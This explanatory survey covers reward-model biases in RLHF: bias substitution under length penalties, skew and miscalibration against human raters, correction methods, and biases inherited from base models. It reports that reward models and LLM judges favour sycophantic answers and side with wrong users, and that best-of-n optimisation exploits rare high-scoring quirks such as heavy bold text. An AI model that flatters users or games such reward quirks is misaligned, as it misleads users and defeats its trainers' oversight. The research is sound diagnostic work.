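*Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment in which penalising response length changed other attributes. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using scores from Skywork-V2-8B minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each version four times.

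Raising the penalty from zero to its largest value shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Neither its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, nor its tendency to give in to users changed by a statistically significant amount.

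Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. The researchers think a model under pressure to be brief drops its hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident language. This is plausible, but accuracy may also have fallen because a model that writes less can leave out steps that help it find the right answer.

A profile could be accurate and still fail to predict this result, because attributes also vary together in the language model's own responses. The paper's proofs use a simplified case in which the score is a weighted sum of attributes that follow a normal distribution. In that case,

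change in the average of attribute j = (1/β) × Σₖ cov(j, k) × cₖ

where cₖ is the reward model's sensitivity to attribute k, and cov(j, k) measures how attributes j and k vary together. The number β sets how strongly training holds the language model to its original behaviour.

Suppose β is 1, length and confidence each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because longer responses contain more hedging. The reward model gives 1 point for each unit of length and 0.5 for each unit of confidence.

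| | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | +0.75 | 0 |
| After removing its sensitivity to length | −0.25 | +0.5 |

The original reward for length discourages confidence just enough to cancel the direct reward for it. Removing the length bias therefore raises confidence, even though the reward model's sensitivity to confidence is still 0.5. The profiles before and after would correctly show that only the sensitivity to length changed.

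The formula also implies that the simple correlation between an attribute and the score, measured across a language model's own responses to a prompt, helps to predict what optimisation will change. If the reward model rewards only facts, and longer responses contain more facts, training will tend to make responses longer. The correlation is still a misleading measure of what the reward model rewards, since in this example length correlates with the score but isn't itself rewarded.

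### What a fixed set of responses can't show

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no test on a fixed set of responses can always show whether correcting a bias will help. The proof describes four language models that start with different correlations between attributes. All four share the same reward model, correction and test responses, so their test results are identical. After optimisation with the corrected scores, true quality rises in two models and falls in the other two. One model in each pair also changes on another bias. Even knowing the true quality of every test response wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on the language model.

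The paper defines bias substitution more broadly than the name suggests, as any change in another bias when quality fails to improve, even if that bias becomes weaker. The other bias does become weaker in the proof's example. Reversing one correlation would make it stronger instead, so the theorem doesn't depend on the bias weakening.

The proof also requires the test responses to differ from those the language model would write. If researchers use the model's own responses and know β, they can estimate the effect of training by weighting each response in proportion to exp(score / β). A profile meant to predict the effect of training should therefore use responses from the model developers plan to train. The estimate is still unreliable if training favours responses the model rarely wrote before.

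The researchers also retested a correction that Zeyu Huang and colleagues published in 2025, which estimates how scores vary with length and removes the trend. Across all the responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models in the test now gave shorter ones higher scores. For three of them, the new correlation was stronger than the original. Best-of-n sampling compares responses to the same prompt, so the overall correlation was the wrong measure. In one case, the correction lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 3.6 points.

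### Rare responses with high scores

Average effects on ordinary responses can also miss the cases that optimisation seeks out. Suppose bold text usually adds 0.1 points, but a response almost entirely in bold gains 5 points. If a language model writes such a response once in 200 attempts, a profile based on ordinary amounts of bold text will show a small effect. With 256 attempts per prompt, the chance of at least one such response is

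1 − 0.995²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.72

If 5 points outweigh every other difference in score, best-of-256 sampling will choose a response almost entirely in bold for 72 percent of prompts, compared with 0.5 percent in ordinary sampling. Testing larger amounts of each attribute would reveal this problem, but testing a larger number of ordinary responses would not.

A direct search for preference reversals, like the one in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, can find weaknesses that are too rare to affect an average. The search starts only from pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, and it chooses what to change using the model's gradients, which show where a small change would affect the score most. However, a language model in training may never produce the texts it finds.

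Flip rates also ignore the scale of the scores, which matters in reinforcement learning. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the language model moves further from its original behaviour. Two reward models with identical flip rates can therefore produce different language models. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends reporting the spread of scores before and after any correction, which would reveal a change in scale.

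## Comparing the profile with what human raters reward

An accurate sensitivity profile shows what raises a reward model's scores, but not whether those things should raise them. Adding a point for detail is probably right when someone asks how to change a bicycle tyre, because a missing step could leave them stuck, but it rewards padding when someone asks what year a war ended. To call a sensitivity a fault, researchers need a standard, such as the choices of human raters, the guideline those raters received, or a set of known correct answers. The same reward model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

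### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with human choices in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which they released in June 2025. For each attribute, they used double rewrites to produce pairs of responses in which one version has more of the attribute. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model gives that version the higher score:

Skew = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

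where Δsᵢ is the score of the version with more of the attribute minus the score of the other version. The human skew rate uses the majority vote of the raters instead. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree:

Miscalibration = (1/N) × Σᵢ |1[Δsᵢ > 0] − 1[most raters prefer the version with more]|

Equal skew rates can hide complete disagreement, as this invented example for length shows.

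| Request | People prefer | Reward model prefers |
|---|---|---|
| How do I change a tyre? | Longer | Shorter |
| How do I file a tax return? | Longer | Shorter |
| What year did the war end? | Shorter | Longer |
| What is the capital of Peru? | Shorter | Longer |

People and the reward model each prefer the longer version half the time, so both have a skew rate of 50 percent, but the miscalibration rate is 100 percent.

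The two skew rates do limit how low miscalibration can go. If the model's skew rate is s and the human rate is h, miscalibration is at least |s − h|. If the model's choices had nothing to do with people's, it would be about

s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)

which is 50 percent when both rates are 50 percent. A miscalibration rate is easier to interpret beside this baseline, because a model can score well or badly on it simply by having a high or low skew rate.

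### Five attributes, judged by people and models

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 requests for each attribute. For length, structure and jargon, they took real questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated requests that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie.

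The researchers tested four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference dataset. The table shows their averages.

| Attribute | Human skew | Reward model skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | About the same as the models | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Under 44% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly below the human rate | 40.6% |
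| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | Far lower than the models | About 61% | Over 50% |

Average miscalibration was 39.4 percent. The limit for length follows from this average and the other four figures.

For sycophancy, similar skew rates hid disagreement. Reward models preferred the more agreeable version about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on two in five pairs. On jargon, the models agreed with people no more often than chance would predict. If their choices were unrelated, skew rates of 47.5 and 20.9 percent would produce a miscalibration rate of about 49 percent, and the actual rate was slightly higher.

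The human majority is an uncertain standard for some attributes because the raters often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues excluded ties and three-way splits, then counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Average agreement was 71.9 percent for length and 74.1 percent for sycophancy, so only about 16 and 22 percent of the votes, respectively, were unanimous. Three people choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25 percent of the time, or about 14 percent if they chose "tie" equally often.

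People preferred shorter responses overall, but the votes give little evidence that they agreed on which pairs were exceptions. Part of the miscalibration for length and sycophancy may therefore be noise in the human votes. If a second group of people judged the same pairs, their rate of disagreement with the first group would show how much, and it would be a realistic target for a reward model. For length, always preferring the shorter response would have produced a miscalibration rate of only 33.7 percent.

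Raters agreed most on vagueness, where about 57 percent of votes were unanimous. But the researchers rated this attribute themselves, because the questions required expertise. They had chosen vagueness as a suspected fault of reward models and regarded a preference for vague answers to scientific questions as a clear flaw. The largest gap between models and people was therefore measured using raters who already had a view about vagueness.

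The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded, as judges. These language models preferred the more sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people did so in about half. The reward models did not share this preference, so a language model's judgments aren't necessarily a better standard than the reward model's own scores.

Newer reward models also disagree with people on unedited responses. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test from a large set of human votes, using pairs in which people preferred the response with the less favoured style. Five reward models agreed with people on only 20 to 51 percent of these pairs. Selecting such pairs makes low agreement likely, so the figures don't estimate how often the models disagree with people in general. But they show that style often outweighed whatever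 had decided the human vote.

### What the training labels can explain

To see where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair had a list-like structure, human raters preferred it 65.5 percent of the time. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4 percent.

They then measured how strongly a difference in each attribute correlated with choices between the rewritten responses. On average, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the model tended to choose the response with more of an attribute, while people tended to choose the one with less. The paper describes the attributes as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but this leaves out the difference in sign, which matters more.

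Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. The results for jargon also fit another explanation. The models preferred jargon in 47.5 percent of the rewritten pairs, no higher than the 54.4 percent in their training labels. Raters in the new study preferred it in only 20.9 percent. In ordinary responses, technical terms often accompany expert content, so the earlier raters may have been rewarding the content. The rewritten pairs separate the two, but the models had little chance to learn from their training data which one people wanted.

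The models' preference for structure was much stronger than the imbalance in the labels, but so was the new raters' preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice an attribute more when it is the main difference between two responses.

### Retraining against an attribute

The researchers tried to correct the models with new training examples. For each attribute, they selected pairs in which neither response had it and used GPT-4o to add it to the response that human raters had labeled as worse. They then retrained separate reward models for each attribute to prefer the other response, with 500 to 1,000 rewritten examples per attribute. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

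| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent after retraining, and accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero. The intervals may be wider than necessary because they treat the results before and after retraining as independent, although both come from the same pairs.

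After retraining, miscalibration rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. Chance could explain both increases, but the retraining data may also have caused them. The original models already matched people's skew rate for structure and were slightly below it for sycophancy, and every new example treated the attribute as a fault, which would push the models further from people.

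For length, retraining reduced the gap between the models' skew rate and the human rate from about 26 points to 11, but miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points. The retrained models preferred longer responses less often, but they were not much better at predicting when people prefer them.

Another version of the experiment combined the examples for length, jargon and vagueness. The models then preferred jargon in just over 23 percent of pairs, close to the human rate of 20.9 percent. Miscalibration for jargon fell by 15.1 points but remained above about 35 percent. If the models and humans had chosen independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on about 34 percent of pairs. The improvement may therefore have come entirely from the models preferring jargon less often, not from recognising when it suited the request.

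### Correct answers as the standard

Disagreement among raters matters less when a question has a known answer. Fein and colleagues (ICML 2026) also tested their five reward models on general knowledge and reasoning questions. A reward model fails these tests when something other than correctness changes which answer it prefers.

The table gives three of their results. The first two columns come from the mathematics test described earlier and show how often each model preferred the short and long correct answers to an incorrect one. The third column shows how often the model preferred the user's wrong answer on questions it got right without a suggestion from the user. The fourth column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

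| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Sides with a wrong user | Loss from uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63.3% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43.1% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.7% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 30.8% | 27.1 |

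The AllenAI model lost 25 points of accuracy when the correct answer became longer, which brought it close to chance. On questions where it had preferred the correct answer without a user's suggestion, it preferred the wrong answer more than half the time when the user suggested it. When users suggested the right answer, it preferred that answer 99.6 percent of the time. A profile that recorded only the model's average sensitivity to agreement would combine desirable agreement with correct users and undesirable agreement with wrong ones.

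Preferring a direct answer is reasonable if the answer is correct, but Fein and colleagues argue that if it is wrong, a reward model should prefer a version that expresses uncertainty. On the mathematics problems, the four newer models did so in only 0.7 to 5.6 percent of cases. The researchers also attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and checked whether a model favoured higher confidence on questions it could answer. The correlation between favouring higher confidence and being able to answer the question ranged from almost zero for the DeBERTa model to 0.35 for Skywork-V2-8B.

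The order of the options in a question also affected the scores. When the researchers listed the possible answers to mathematics problems in a sentence, moving the correct one from first to last changed accuracy by 4.4 to 37.2 points, depending on the model. The DeBERTa model was more accurate when the correct option came last, and the others were more accurate when it came first. Order doesn't affect an answer's quality, so the ideal sensitivity to it is zero.

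They also checked whether rewards favored the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, they measured how much more or less likely the text was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16 percent of the variation in how the responses ranked. These are correlations across existing responses, so a style could also earn higher rewards because the models that write in it give better answers.

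For some of these faults, Fein and colleagues found a correction that requires no retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal numbers over long correct answers and over short ones, took the difference as the direction that represents length, and removed it:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

where h is the list of internal numbers for a response and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. This raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct answers from 56.2 to 75.5 percent. A similar correction reduced the average loss from uncertainty to nearly zero. Removing the directions for length, uncertainty and order together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

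The same approach failed for agreement with the user. It couldn't reduce agreement with users who are wrong without also reducing agreement with those who are right or causing other problems. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and subtracting one fixed direction can't account for that.

These tests cover only questions with verifiable answers. They can't show how long a condolence letter should be or whether a joke suits a request, so researchers still need human judgement for such responses.

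### Preferences that come from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models inherit some preferences from the language models they are built on, rather than learning them all from raters.

The researchers compared ten open reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They ran the single-token search described earlier on 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In the results, they looked up words from psychologists' lists for two groups of values, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", while communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

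Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). In one earlier comparison of two reward models with the same developer and preference data, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

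Before reward training, the language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to the words. To test whether preference data would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. With about 100,000 pairs or more from another dataset, it became much smaller.

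More training data did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. Those based on Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between the Llama-based and Gemma-based versions of GRM, even though their developers had used more than 630,000 pairs. GRMs are reward models trained to keep some of their base model's ability to generate text. Two of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested are GRMs, one based on each family, so averaging the four could hide differences of this kind.

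The experiment suggests a way to separate the influence of raters from that of the base model. If two reward models are trained the same way on the same labels but start from different language models, the raters alone can't explain a difference between their profiles. A sensitivity that both models share could come from the raters or from the base models. The direct evidence covers only one-word answers and a few groups of values, so it doesn't show how much of a preference for length or jargon comes from the base model.

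### What people reward in ordinary responses

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measures human reactions to 29,347 ordinary responses from 21 language models, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten responses. The ratings come from the PRISM dataset, which is unrelated to Yamamoto and Kuroki's paper of the same name. For the dataset, 1,396 people wrote prompts in late 2023, received up to four responses to each, and rated every response from 1 to 100.

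The researchers used regression to estimate how features of the text were associated with the ratings. They compared responses to the same prompt and controlled for which language model wrote each response and where the response appeared on the screen. The table shows the difference in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
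| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association, although people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually preferred the shorter version. These results are compatible because the longer responses differed in kind. Half of the PRISM responses had 57 words or fewer, so many of the longer ones probably added something useful. In the later study, GPT-4o was told to lengthen a response without changing anything else, which encourages padding. The association with length in the regression may also reflect the value of added information.

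The associations also depended on the request. The weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and by 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics. In those conversations, the penalty for refusals was 1.18 points smaller. A reward model that gave length the same weight for every request would score some responses differently from these raters, even if its average weight matched theirs.

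The twelve text features explained only a modest part of what people liked. Language model identity and response position accounted for 19.5 percent of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding the features raised this to 25.6 percent. When people compared two responses from the same language model, the weights predicted their choice only 54.8 percent of the time.

Other groups of raters reward different things. In *GeoArena* (2025), people voted on explanations of where a photograph was taken. Longer explanations did better, but headings and bold or italic text had slightly negative weights. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to search several preference datasets for features that predict people's choices. They found that Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while the raters behind PRISM and Anthropic's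 HH-RLHF disliked both. A reward model's sensitivity to humour could therefore match one group's preferences and contradict another's.

Language models are an imperfect substitute for human raters. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared human and language-model judges feature by feature while holding length constant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only judge that disfavored responses that take a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI. The automatic search for reward model biases used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its only judge, so a feature counted as a bias in that search may partly reflect the judge's own preferences.

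### When raters depart from their guideline

Agreement with raters is the wrong goal if raters reward things that their guidelines tell them to ignore. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gives evidence that they do. When the researchers varied how assertive responses sounded and had people check them for specific errors, assertiveness strongly biased judgements of factual accuracy. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that training on human preference scores makes language models more assertive. The penalty for uncertainty that Fein and colleagues measured could therefore come partly from raters, and a reward model that shared it would appear well calibrated when compared with human ratings.

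Raters can make this mistake while trying to follow the guideline. Before the PRISM conversations, participants stated how important seven attributes were to them. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who cared more about an attribute gave more weight to a text feature meant to represent it, such as cautionary phrases for safety. The average difference was 0.09 rating points, indistinguishable from zero.

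The text features were poor measures of what people perceived. When Chen and colleagues used other participants' impressions of the language model that wrote each response, the average difference rose to 0.93 points and was clearly above zero. People's ratings were therefore somewhat consistent with their priorities, but their perceptions depended on features that the survey didn't mention. For example, people perceived longer responses as more factual, so a rater who has to reward accuracy may unintentionally reward length.

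Sometimes raters have no clear guideline to depart from. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that instructions to raters may be ambiguous or poorly documented, which makes it hard to trace their effect on the labels. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) discusses an analysis by Buyl and colleagues of which principle takes priority when two conflict, and reports that this order differs between datasets and raters. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), more than 3,600 people in five countries were told to follow their own opinion instead of an external rubric, so disagreement between them can't count as an error under those instructions.

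A majority vote hides such disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that language-model judges pick a winner about as often when people are divided as when they largely agree. The miscalibration rate has a similar limitation because it counts a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. Reporting the rate separately for unanimous and divided votes would show whether a reward model contradicts a preference that raters share or only favors one side where they disagree.

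Where a clear guideline exists, researchers can compare it with both the raters' choices and the reward model's scores. For example, a guideline may penalise padding while the reward model scores padded answers higher. If the raters who labelled its training data also chose the padded versions when padding was the only difference, the labels are a likely source of the problem. If they chose the concise versions, the cause is more likely to be a correlation in the training data or the base model. The test has to use the same raters or similar ones, because the results for jargon show how much two groups can differ.

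Developers may also decide to overrule their raters. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples in that dataset improved safety by 37 percent without reducing general performance. A reward model trained on the new labels should disagree with the original voters on those examples, so a higher miscalibration rate there would mean the correction had worked.
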